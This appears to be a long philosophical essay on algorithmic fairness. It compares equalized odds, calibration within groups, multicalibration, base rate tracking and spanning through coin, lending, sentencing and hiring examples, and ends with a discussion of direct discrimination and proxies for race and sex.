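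A forecaster could satisfy all eleven criteria in Hedden's example, but only by discarding information about room A. Suppose the forecaster gives each person there with a 0.75 coin a 63% chance of being scored 0.6, gives each person with a 0.125 coin a 30% chance of that score, and scores anyone who doesn't get 0.6 as 0.4. On average, ten people will get each score, and six of those with 0.6 and four of those with 0.4 will flip heads, as in room B. The scores are then calibrated and the error rates match, but the number of mistakes in room A doubles from 4 to 8 and nobody in room B is better off. The forecaster cannot instead lower room B's error rates to match room A's, because the labels in room B do not contain enough information.

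Developers can do something similar with real scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a given threshold, and gives an algorithm that searches for the most accurate scores that do so. On the COMPAS data, the algorithm removed the disparity in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. As Chouldechova proved, predictive parity for the flags must still fail when base rates differ. In a lending application, the algorithm raised both profit and creditworthy people's chances of a loan, compared with leaving out sensitive facts. The loss from equalizing error rates is therefore not always as large as in the coin example, but it depends on how well the lender can tell borrowers apart.

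Equalizing error rates can also hurt the people it should protect, as Sharad Goel argued in a talk announced as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. For example, a bank can lower a group's false positive rate by approving more of its riskier applicants, but some of them will default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Goel proposes instead to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly, as the coin algorithm does.

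### Are people like coins?

An obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody gains or loses anything from the coin predictions, so the predictions cannot be unfair. Hedden replies that this concedes that the algorithm is fair. He adds that even if the example included prizes and penalties that depended on the prediction, the algorithm would still not treat anyone worse because of their room.

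In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the argument works for coins but deny that it covers most real predictions. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and someone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can measure a defendant's chance of reoffending this way, so the developers of COMPAS used the records of thousands of other defendants. A criterion that is unnecessary for predictions from a person's own record might still be necessary for predictions from other people's records.

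To show that the difference matters morally, Viganò and colleagues describe a car insurer that can set a customer's premium using either a model trained only on that customer's driving or one trained on many drivers, some of whom share the customer's age and sex. With the second model, the customer may pay more because of how strangers drive. They think this is wrong unless something outweighs it, because it fails to treat the customer as an individual. Large benefits might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, which equalized odds might ensure. They do not claim to know which criterion would ensure this, and conclude only that Hedden has given developers no reason to rule any of them out.

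However, a variation in Hedden's paper makes this reply less convincing. It works with any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts real behavior, such as loan default. If the borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random, the error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This remains true if the lender trained the algorithm on thousands of other people's records. Using other people's data may well wrong the borrower, but it does not by itself make equal error rates between groups a requirement. Because the rooms are random, the example leaves out any connection between a group and the reason some of its members are hard to predict.

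### Evidence that disadvantaged people cannot supply

Grant, a philosopher who defends equalized odds, emphasizes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, living in a poor neighborhood predicts default, so a reliable borrower who lives there has trouble showing that they are reliable. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

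Suppose a rich and a poor neighborhood each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 would repay. No applicant with a long record of repaid debts would default. In the rich neighborhood, 720 of the 800 reliable borrowers have such a record, but in the poor one only 400 do, because banks rarely lent there before. Among applicants without such a record, 71% would default in the rich neighborhood and 33% in the poor one. A lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 20% will therefore approve everyone with a long record and refuse everyone without one. Its false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers it refuses, is 10% in the rich neighborhood and 50% in the poor one. As in the coin example, the base rates are equal and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. But here the unclear cases are concentrated in one group because of how banks treated that group in the past.

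The lender in this example has no prejudice. Dorst, in *Bayesian Injustice*, describes the same problem in university admissions, where a committee knows more about prestigious colleges and so can judge their applicants with more confidence. His simplified case also uses coins, each of which lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. The committee tosses each coin from one bucket once and each coin from the other twice. If both kinds of coin are equally common, a single head raises the chance that a coin favors heads to 67%, while two heads raise it to 80%. A committee with few places will therefore fill them with coins it tossed twice, even if the buckets are equally good. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) calls such gaps "the disparate impact of uncertainty" and finds that they can persist when predictions ignore group membership and tend to widen when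 predictions are imprecise.

This gives the refused borrowers a good complaint, but it may not show that fairness requires equal error rates, because other remedies are possible. The lender could ask for records of rent and utility payments, which would help it identify reliable applicants in the poor neighborhood. It could also equalize the false positive rates by refusing more of the reliable applicants in the rich neighborhood, but that would help no one.

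Grant also defends equalized odds by changing what counts as an error. In the coin example, someone whose coin favors heads but lands tails ordinarily counts as a false positive. Grant's version of equalized odds instead compares predictions with facts already settled at the time of prediction, such as how each coin is weighted. By that standard, Hedden's algorithm classifies everyone correctly in both rooms, so it satisfies equalized odds and is no longer a counterexample. In practice, auditors cannot measure Grant's error rates directly, because they have records of who defaulted but not of who was a bad risk at the time of the loan.

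### Whether the algorithm or its setting is unfair

Other critics accept the verdict about coins but deny that much follows from it about race or class. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, propose that a model is just only if developers could not improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Their reason is that much of the technology for measuring people works best for the better-off. For instance, exam-monitoring software performs worse on darker skin partly because its makers treated lighter skin as normal. Anyone who adopts such a model helps to perpetuate the original injustice, which is more serious when the adopter is a state or large company than when it is a small contractor.

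The coin algorithm satisfies this principle, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictions for room B. Lazar and Stone also say that an innocent statistical cause, such as infra-marginality, makes a gap less unjust. But the lender in the example above could improve its predictions for the poor neighborhood by collecting rent records, and the gap results from past exclusion, so they would judge the two cases differently even though the statistics have the same structure. On their view, Hedden's example leaves out the features that cause the injustices he wants to analyze. They add that the algorithm would start to seem less fair if the same people played repeatedly for real benefits and burdens.

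In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach frame the problem as one of treating like cases alike. A model may treat two applicants with the same savings as identical even if one of them faced discrimination at work and had to save from lower wages. They argue that an algorithm alone cannot identify which cases are relevantly similar under structural injustice, so relying on it is procedurally unjust. They want developers to take the effects of injustice into account and human decision-makers to deliberate cautiously about them. These measures are meant to improve comparisons between cases and do not guarantee equal error rates.

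Hedden can agree that something is unfair in these cases, but he replies that the unfairness may lie outside the algorithm, in social conditions or in what people do with the predictions. He compares this to a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. A fee for driving at rush hour may burden poorer drivers, but the city can keep the fee simple and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could pair an accurate risk tool with criminal justice reform, or a court could change the threshold at which it detains people. Hedden accepts that when such measures are politically impossible, there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

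After this concession, both sides could tell the lender to collect the rent records. They disagree about what is wrong if the lender doesn't, and about who is responsible. Lazar and Stone hold that the model itself is unjust, so its engineers are responsible. They still want to assess predictions separately from decisions, partly because engineers who adjust predictions to promote their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Hedden's view makes it easier for a vendor to blame society or the customer. That is a reason to be cautious about how companies might use his argument, but it doesn't refute it.

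Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, makes a similar distinction but places the boundary differently. He holds that a procedure is fair if its predictive values are equal across groups, and treats the burdens on individuals as a matter of distributive justice, which requires those burdens to be proportionate. The coin algorithm fails his test because its positive predictive values differ between groups (3/4 and 3/5). Hinsch could answer that mathematical models are neither fair nor unfair until people use them in a social practice, so the coins are not a proper test. But defenders of equalized odds could give the same answer, so he cannot use the coin example against them.

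### Caring equally about mistakes

Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy start instead from the harm that mistakes do. They hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about the members of each group. For Long, this means giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors, whichever group they affect.

The weight that a decision-maker gives to errors determines the threshold. Suppose a court must decide whether to detain a defendant whose chance of reoffending is *p*. If it detains the defendant, it risks a false positive, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cost(FP). If it releases the defendant, it risks a false negative, and the expected cost is *p* × cost(FN). Detention has the lower expected cost when

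*p* > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN))

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If wrongly detaining someone is twice as bad as wrongly releasing someone, it rises to 2/3. The same formula gives the profit-seeking lender's threshold of 0.2.

Caring equally about two groups does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose that in Hedden's example a prediction of heads means detention, and the court raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 for both rooms. Room A's error rates stay the same because the court still flags everyone with a 0.75 coin. In room B the court no longer flags anyone, so the false positive rate falls from 40% to zero and the false negative rate rises from 40% to 100%. Room A now has the higher false positive rate instead of room B, although the court valued the two rooms equally throughout.

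Equal care may require different thresholds. Bail that is too high can be a greater burden on people who are already disadvantaged, for example because they cannot borrow the money and lose their jobs in jail. If wrongful detention harms one group twice as much as another and all other harms are equal, the formula gives a threshold of 0.67 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Long accepts this consequence. A court that set different thresholds for racial groups would be treating people differently by race, which many people regard as unfair for other reasons. It could avoid this by asking about each defendant's job and dependents. The harm to crime victims also matters, because a higher threshold means that more people who will reoffend go free.

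How bad each error is also depends on what the institution does with a flag. Suppose Broward County had used COMPAS to offer people help with housing and work instead of using it to decide on pretrial release. A false positive would waste a place in the program, and a false negative would leave someone without help. If the false negative is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2. If the county had offered help based on the original flags, White defendants who reoffended would have had more to complain about than Black defendants who reoffended, because COMPAS missed a larger share of the White reoffenders.

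Hedden concludes that no gap in error rates is harmful in itself, since its effects depend on the harms and benefits attached to each outcome. A defender of equalized odds could reply that the requirement should cover only errors that burden the person being judged. That would explain why the gap in false positives matters when a positive prediction leads to detention but not when it leads to help with housing. But it would not answer Hedden's coin argument. Even if every prediction of heads carried a penalty, the algorithm would still not disadvantage anyone because of their room.

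### Unequal error rates as evidence

Even if unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, they may be a sign of unfairness elsewhere. Deborah Hellman, the law professor who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds this view about differences in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that worries more about wrongly detaining White defendants than Black ones will tend to produce different ratios for the two groups. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so a difference suggests unequal concern without proving it. Babic and Johnson King (2025) likewise treat a difference in this ratio as prima facie evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about the groups. The coin example shows that this evidence is inconclusive even when base rates are equal. The false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in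 room B, although the algorithm used the same threshold for both.

Comparing people who are alike can give better evidence. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes applying equalized odds and predictive parity to matched pairs, such as a Black and a White defendant who are similar in every respect except race. Matching removes differences in risk that have other sources, so the criteria no longer have to conflict. The coin example is not a counterexample to this version, because nobody in room A has the same coin as anyone in room B, so there are no pairs to compare. Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS partly took this approach. When she compared defendants of similar age, sex, record and charge, the racial gap in wrong flags shrank but did not disappear.

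Deciding which characteristics to match is difficult. If a bank refuses a Black applicant because of a low income, an auditor who compares only people with equal incomes will find nothing wrong. Some philosophers think race consists partly in such social disadvantages, in which case matching on income removes some of what the auditor set out to study. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) proves that several statistical criteria can agree once an auditor compares people who share suitable characteristics, but warns that the choice of characteristics can permit discrimination based on them. Matching on prior arrests, for instance, would hide the effect of heavier policing.

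Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, extends the evidential view to all the statistical criteria. He observes that auditors treat a violation of a criterion as proof that a system is unfair, which assumes that the criterion is necessary for fairness. Developers train a system to satisfy a criterion and then treat the system as fair, which assumes that the criterion is sufficient. Fleisher argues that every criterion has counterexamples to both assumptions, and that how strongly a violation suggests unfairness depends on the task and on what people already know about it. In the coin example, we know exactly how the algorithm works and why the error rates differ, so the gap gives us no reason to suspect unfairness. We know much less about COMPAS, whose code is a trade secret and whose records come from police who may not arrest everyone equally often. A false positive rate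 twice as high for Black defendants is therefore a good reason to examine the inputs, the arrest data and the threshold.

Hedden accepts that violations can be evidence, so he and Fleisher would both expect an auditor to look for the cause of a gap. On this view, it is risky for a developer to start by forcing the error rates to match. The lender in the earlier example could match them by refusing reliable people in the rich neighborhood at random. Reliable borrowers in the poor neighborhood would still be unable to show that they are reliable, and the next auditor to compare false positive rates would find no gap to investigate.

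## Whether a risk score must mean the same thing for every group

Hedden's algorithm for labeled coins always satisfies calibration within groups, so his argument leaves open whether fairness requires it. The usual argument for requiring calibration is that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who receives it.

### The argument from equal meaning

Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk score is above 0.65. Among defendants with a score of 0.7, 80% of the men reoffend but only 60% of the women. The court applies one rule to everybody, yet the women it detains at this score are, on average, less dangerous than its own threshold requires. The argument generalizes from such cases:

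1. If a score is not calibrated within groups, the same score can be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group.
2. A decision-maker who takes such a score at face value will hold the groups to different standards of risk.
3. It is unfair to hold people to different standards because of their group.
4. So a fair score must be calibrated within groups.

Hedden finds this argument compelling but notes that it may support only the looser version of calibration, which Chouldechova applied to COMPAS. If half of the people in every group who score 0.8 reoffend, the score is too high by the same amount for every group. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, replies that these people may still be assessed unfairly, because the score exaggerates the danger they pose. That complaint is non-comparative, since it would remain even if there were only one group.

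In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman accepts that equal predictive accuracy gives a score the same meaning for each group. But she thinks such accuracy mainly concerns what a judge should believe, and a judge with accurate beliefs still has to decide how to treat people.

### Everyone belongs to many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot deliver the equal meaning that its defenders promise. Suppose 400 defendants have a score of 0.7, and they reoffend as follows:

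| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| White | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| All | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 280 of 400 |

At this score, the tool is calibrated by race and by sex, because 70% of each racial group and 70% of each sex reoffend. But only 60% of the Black women do. A judge estimating a particular Black woman's risk would get 70% from the rate for Black people or for women, but 60% from the rate for Black women. Taking her age or job into account might give a different number.

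Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates of the outcome, and the rates alone do not determine which class gives that person's probability. In Hu's example, a tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and Emily, a White woman of 20, has a score of 8 out of 10. The judge would estimate her risk at 80% based on her race or her age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three.

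Hu concludes that calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right reference class for her. Calibration would guarantee that scores mean the same thing for everyone only if the calibrated groups included the right class for each person, so that no further fact about anyone would change the estimate. Hu thinks the groups are very unlikely to meet this condition. A judge who knew the right class for each defendant could look up its rate and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

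Requiring calibration in every group does not help, because only a perfect predictor can achieve it. Some groups contain just one person, who either has the outcome or does not. The rate in such a group is 100% or zero, so a calibrated score must be 1 or 0. Tolerating small errors barely changes this. Stewart proves that a score is within five percentage points of calibration for every group only if each person's score is within five points of the truth, which means at least 0.95 for everyone who has the outcome and at most 0.05 for everyone else.

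A defender of calibration could say that it was only ever meant to make scores accurate on average. Hu answers that accurate average scores for one of a defendant's groups are "cold comfort" to that defendant. Hedden's notion of unfairness "in virtue of" group membership has a further problem. Even if a woman's score is wrong, statistics alone cannot show that it is wrong because she is a woman, since she also belongs to other groups.

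These objections weaken the claim that calibration guarantees equal meaning more than they weaken the complaint about miscalibration. If a court knows that a score of 0.7 means an 80% risk for men and a 60% risk for women, and knows nothing else about the defendants, it is hard to see how it could justify ignoring the difference. Hu would reply that a court with little information has to pick a reference class, but that this does not make the class a good one. She leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason, such as helping to detect other kinds of unfairness.

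### Calibrating for many groups at once

A natural response to the table is to calibrate the tool separately for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Stewart shows that the tool is then also calibrated by race and by sex. The rate among Black people with a given score is a weighted average of the rates among Black men and Black women with that score, so if both of those rates match the score, the average does too. But as the table shows, a tool can be calibrated by race and by sex without being calibrated for each of the four groups.

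Stewart compares the problem to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so those it hired later were among the first to lose their jobs. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two. It also pointed out that the company had employed women before 1964, but those women were White.

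Sometimes no imperfect score can be calibrated for even two simple classifications at once, such as race and sex. Stewart gives an example with three people, applied here to reoffending. A Black man and a Black woman reoffend, and a White man does not. Since the only woman reoffends, calibration by sex requires her score to be 1. An imperfect score must then give both men 0.5, since one of the two reoffends. But the only Black person with a score of 0.5 reoffends, so the score is not calibrated by race. Larger populations usually leave more room for a score that is calibrated both ways, but developers cannot know in advance whether one exists, because that depends on who will reoffend.

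Computer scientists have developed a more general method called multicalibration. The developer lists many groups, which may overlap, and the score must be approximately calibrated in all of them. A program looks for a group on the list whose members have the outcome noticeably more or less often than their score implies, corrects their scores, and repeats the search. In the table, it would raise the scores of Black men and White women to 0.8 and lower those of Black women and White men to 0.6, reducing the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.20. The process must eventually stop because every sufficiently large correction reduces the error, which cannot fall below zero.

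Multicalibration answers the complaint of the Black women in the table, and of any other group that the developer lists and has enough data to check. Hu accepts that it can make scores more accurate but denies that it solves the reference class problem, because the people affected by any remaining errors form groups for which the score is still miscalibrated. This is true, but a defender of multicalibration could reply that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing only across groups that matter morally, such as races, sexes and their combinations. The defender must then justify that list. Stewart, following Amartya Sen, warns that the list can change. If a ruler decided to persecute people born between nine and ten in the morning, hour of birth would start to matter.

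### A calibrated lender who refuses good borrowers

A risk score can be perfectly calibrated by race and still come from a bad procedure. Suppose a lender ignores income and uses the average default rate of each applicant's neighborhood as their risk score. Two neighborhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 applicants. In North, 800 are White and 200 are Black, and 10% default. In South, 200 are White and 800 are Black, and 30% default. Within each neighborhood, Black and White applicants default at the same rate, so the score is calibrated by race.

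The lender's scores are therefore 0.1 and 0.3. They are calibrated by race, since 30% of applicants with a score of 0.3 default, whether they are Black or White. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender refuses everyone in South, including 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants.

Now suppose that half of South's applicants of each race have steady incomes, and that 50 of these 500 people would default, compared with 250 of the other 500. If the lender approved everyone in South with a steady income, 10% of them would default, the same rate as in North. Instead it turns away 450 people who would have repaid, and gives up $250,000 in profit at the earlier lender's $1,000 gain per repaid loan and $4,000 loss per default. A lender might do this out of laziness, or because it wants to keep Black customers away and knows that neighborhood can stand in for race.

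Stewart makes the same point about crime. A tool that gives each person the base rate of their group is calibrated, but an innocent person from a group with a high base rate has grounds for complaint. Hedden also doubts that calibration is sufficient, because fairness may also depend on how an algorithm works internally. Multicalibration would catch this lender if the list of groups included people with steady incomes, which requires data on income.

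### When calibration requires looking at the group

Some institutions try to be fair by withholding race or sex from the model. Hedden describes a case in which this makes calibration impossible. The coins from his earlier example no longer have labels, and all anyone knows is that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. An algorithm that doesn't use the room must give everyone the same score. If the rooms are the same size, the best score is 0.2, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. The only way to calibrate the algorithm is to base its scores on the room.

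Hedden says this may be a dilemma in which any choice is unfair in some respect. If fairness requires only one of calibration and blindness, he would keep calibration. An algorithm that scores people by room resembles the lender that scores them by neighborhood, except that the lender chose to ignore income and the algorithm has no better information to use.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people judge ordinary hiring quite differently. In an example from *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee assesses every applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of sex:

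| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Of these, actually qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Share actually qualified | 84% | 27% |

A favorable verdict is much stronger evidence for a man than for a woman. But changing the name on an application would not change the result. Researchers who test employers by sending out matched applications would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with them. To make a favorable verdict equally strong evidence for both sexes, the committee would have to take sex into account, for example by demanding more from women.

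He then sets out three claims that cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it is unfair in sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He considers possible differences, but none convinces him. If a committee and a computer program reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange to call only the program unfair. It also does not seem to matter that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit, since avoiding prison is a benefit too. He therefore suggests giving up the claim about sentencing and holding instead that miscalibration is unfair unless it results from a difference in base rates.

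The same problem arises with scores, so a defender of calibration would gain little by objecting that "qualified" is a verdict and that Hedden already denies that verdicts must be equally reliable for each group. Of the 260 applicants with a favorable verdict, 180 are qualified, so the committee could give all 260 a score of 0.69. That score would be accurate overall, but 84% of the men who received it would be qualified, compared with 27% of the women. To calibrate it for each group, the committee would have to mark down women with good applications because few other women are qualified, which many people would consider a clear case of sex discrimination.

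Better evidence would reduce the conflict. If the committee were right 99% of the time, about 98% of the men and 80% of the women it judged qualified would actually be qualified. Until it has such evidence, it must choose between treating identical applications alike and making its verdicts equally informative for men and women. In this example, treating identical applications alike seems fairer.

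### Who relies on the score

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, suggest that whether a risk score must mean the same thing for every group depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair only if it is discriminatory, which by their definition usually means that it makes members of one group worse off than others because they belong to that group.

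In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service whose scores are meant to be the chance that they will enjoy each film. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. At a chance of enjoyment *p*, watching is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever *p* is above 0.5. If every value of *p* is equally common, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, capped at 1. He then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, including some he will probably dislike, and gains only 0.21. Bob is worse off because he trusted a score that was less accurate for men, and Loi and Heitz call this discrimination.

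Equal error rates would not necessarily protect a man using a film recommendation service. The service could recommend as many bad films to men as to women, but if men had a 10% chance of enjoying a recommended film and women had a 40% chance, men would be more likely to waste their time on one.

In the second case, a judge decides on parole using a high-risk or low-risk label that has equal error rates for men and women but is not calibrated. Loi and Heitz assume that the only relevant harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same average harm, so neither sex can complain of discrimination. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and they acknowledge that other assumptions might lead to other requirements. Still, the contrast helps explain why calibration matters so much when people act on their own scores,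 as patients do when deciding whether to have an operation.

### Weaker requirements

Other philosophers have looked for a weaker condition that keeps what is attractive about calibration. Benjamin Eva proposes base rate tracking. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define it as the requirement that the difference between a group's average score and its base rate be the same for every group. The idea is that an algorithm may treat one group as riskier than another only to the extent that the group's base rate is higher.

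An airport example shows what base rate tracking adds to the looser version of calibration. Suppose a tool gives each passenger a score of 0.9 or 0.1. In each of two groups, 2% of passengers with the high score and 1% of those with the low score carry a banned item, so the scores mean the same thing for both groups. But the tool gives the high score to 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The average scores are therefore 0.82 and 0.18, although the groups' base rates are 1.9% and 1.1%. The tool fails base rate tracking because the gap between the average scores is far larger than the gap between the base rates. It also fails full calibration, since both scores are far higher than the actual rates.

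Eva also argues that fairness does not require calibration, using a case that Hu reports. An insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups below are equally large:

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young drivers with a score of 5% are riskier than old drivers with the same score, while at 10% the old drivers are riskier. Both age groups average a score of 7.5% and a risk of 3.75%, so the tool satisfies base rate tracking, and Eva considers it fair to both. Hu disagrees, because an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and it hardly helps that driver that old drivers with bad credit are scored leniently. Young drivers can also object that the insurer sorts them by a fact unrelated to their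 risk. Hu adds that base rate tracking also faces the reference class problem, because a group's base rate may not be the right probability for a given member.

Nor does base rate tracking avoid the conflict with equal error rates, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove. Here equalized odds means that people without the outcome have the same average score *x* in every group, and people with it have the same average score *y*. In a group with base rate *p*, the average score minus the base rate is

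(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* − *p* = *x* + *p*(*y* − *x* − 1)

If base rates differ, this can be equal across groups only if *y* − *x* = 1, which again requires perfect prediction.

Nielsen and Stewart propose a condition called spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If a quarter of a group reoffends and every member has a score above 0.25, the tool violates spanning and is too harsh on the group as a whole. Unlike base rate tracking, spanning is compatible with equalized odds. Suppose two of the three people in one group reoffend, and two of the four in another. A tool gives one reoffender in each group a score of 1 and everybody else 0. It misses half the reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags nobody, so it satisfies equalized odds. Both base rates lie between 0 and 1, so it also satisfies spanning.

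The drawback of this compatibility is that spanning rules out very little. Any tool that gives at least one person in each group a score of 1 and another a score of 0 satisfies it, however badly it scores everyone else. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they never meant spanning to be sufficient, and that a developer who assigned such scores carelessly would probably violate equalized odds.

Base rate tracking and spanning both follow from calibration, so the lender that scores people by neighborhood satisfies them too. An auditor who compared error rates would at least have a reason to investigate, because this lender refuses 76% of the Black applicants who would repay and 16% of the White ones. If it considered the incomes of applicants from South, those rates would fall to 27% and 6%.

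## Direct discrimination and proxies for race and sex

A lender could score applicants by neighborhood, without asking about race, and still reject most of the Black applicants who would repay. Whether this is direct discrimination depends on what it means to treat people worse because of their race, and on when a permitted trait, such as neighborhood, counts as a proxy for race.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) defines discriminating against someone, fairly uncontroversially, as treating them worse than others because they have, or seem to have, a feature that the others lack. Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) follows Hu in distinguishing two readings of "because". On the reasons view, a decision-maker discriminates by race only if they take race as a reason for acting. On the causes view, it is enough that race made a difference. Suppose Jack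 sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring, but an unconscious prejudice makes a Black candidate look less qualified to him. He discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view. A statistical model has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons view there is discrimination only if a person set the model up to discriminate, while on the causes view there can be discrimination without anyone intending it.

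### What makes direct discrimination wrong

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a 2018 case in which a résumé-ranking model at Amazon learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Most people think this was wrong, but philosophers give different explanations of why discrimination is wrong, and some fit a model better than others.

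Benjamin Eidelson thinks discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect, for example by giving someone's interests less weight than they deserve. A model gives nobody's interests any weight, so it can't disrespect anyone, but the people who build or use it can. A manager who learned about the chess club problem and kept using the model, because rejected women did not seem worth the trouble, would disrespect them. But if the developers tested the model carefully and still missed the problem, they showed no disrespect on Eidelson's account, and any complaint must rest on something else, such as the harm.

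Hellman herself thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it expresses that they are of lower worth. What an action expresses depends on its social context and not only on what anyone intended. Rejecting people whose surnames start with a certain letter would be silly but would not normally demean them, whereas rejecting women often does. A company can therefore demean people by using a model even if no bad attitude is involved. It is less clear what a company expresses through one of a model's thousands of weights if nobody has looked at it. Hellman could answer that a rule has a meaning before anyone discovers it, but this is easier to accept for a penalty on the word "women's" than for an obscure combination of traits.

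Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that this matters more if they were already badly off. His account applies equally to models, since missing out on a job harms an applicant just as much whether a person or a model rejected her. But some discrimination does no harm. If Amazon's model had rejected a woman who then found a better job elsewhere, many people would still say that she was wronged.

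Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can take away a freedom people are entitled to, the freedom to make choices about their lives without having to treat their race or sex as a drawback. A woman who leaves the chess club off her résumé to get past the software has lost some of that freedom, even though the model has no attitudes. Every hiring rule gives applicants something to take into account, so Moreau has to explain which traits people are entitled not to worry about. In later work she treats lost freedom as one of several wrongs, alongside subordination and the denial of basic goods.

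Only Eidelson's account requires someone to have a faulty attitude. Defenders of the other three can object to what a model does without showing that anyone had such an attitude, though they may disagree about which cases are wrong.

### Why deleting race or sex achieves little

After race and sex are removed from the data, other facts often carry the same information. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and three features of a résumé each appear in 30% of women's résumés and 10% of men's. If the features are independent of one another within each sex, a résumé with a given one of these features has a 75% chance of being a woman's, and a résumé with all three has a 96% chance. If women have lower ratings in the employer's records, a model trained on those records without sex will tend to give the features a negative weight.

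Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that proxy discrimination happens whenever a protected attribute helps to predict the outcome and the permitted data cannot measure the underlying cause more directly. Banning the obvious proxies leads the model to use less obvious ones, such as the way people write. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (2025) reviews evidence that employers can infer an applicant's sex even from a résumé without a name.

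Removing information sometimes helps. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes a program that was better at recognizing statements from people who appeared often in its training text. Masking names and pronouns during training made it fairer without making it less accurate overall. The bias in that case was tied to the masked words, whereas deleting race could not have fixed the hospital cost model, which never used it. An institution that never records race will also find it hard to check how its model treats different races.

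### Four accounts of a proxy

If deleting race is not enough, an institution might also delete proxies for race, but it then needs to know what makes a trait a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four answers, which differ in how they classify three cases.

In the first case, suppose an employer has records on 500 male and 500 female software engineers, and supervisors rated 70% of the men and 50% of the women as successful. Twenty of the women went to women's colleges such as Wellesley and Smith, and supervisors rated ten of them as successful. A model trained on these records marks down graduates of women's colleges. The second case is the neighborhood lender, which approves everyone in mostly White North and refuses everyone in mostly Black South. The third is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the US Supreme Court considered a law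 that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men.

| A proxy is a trait that... | Women's colleges | ZIP code in lending | Veterans' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| correlates strongly with the protected attribute | In one direction | Yes, where housing is segregated | In one direction |
| predicts the outcome only because of that correlation | Yes | No | No |
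| picks out the people it does because of past injustice | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| someone uses in order to select by the protected attribute | No | No | No, the Court held |

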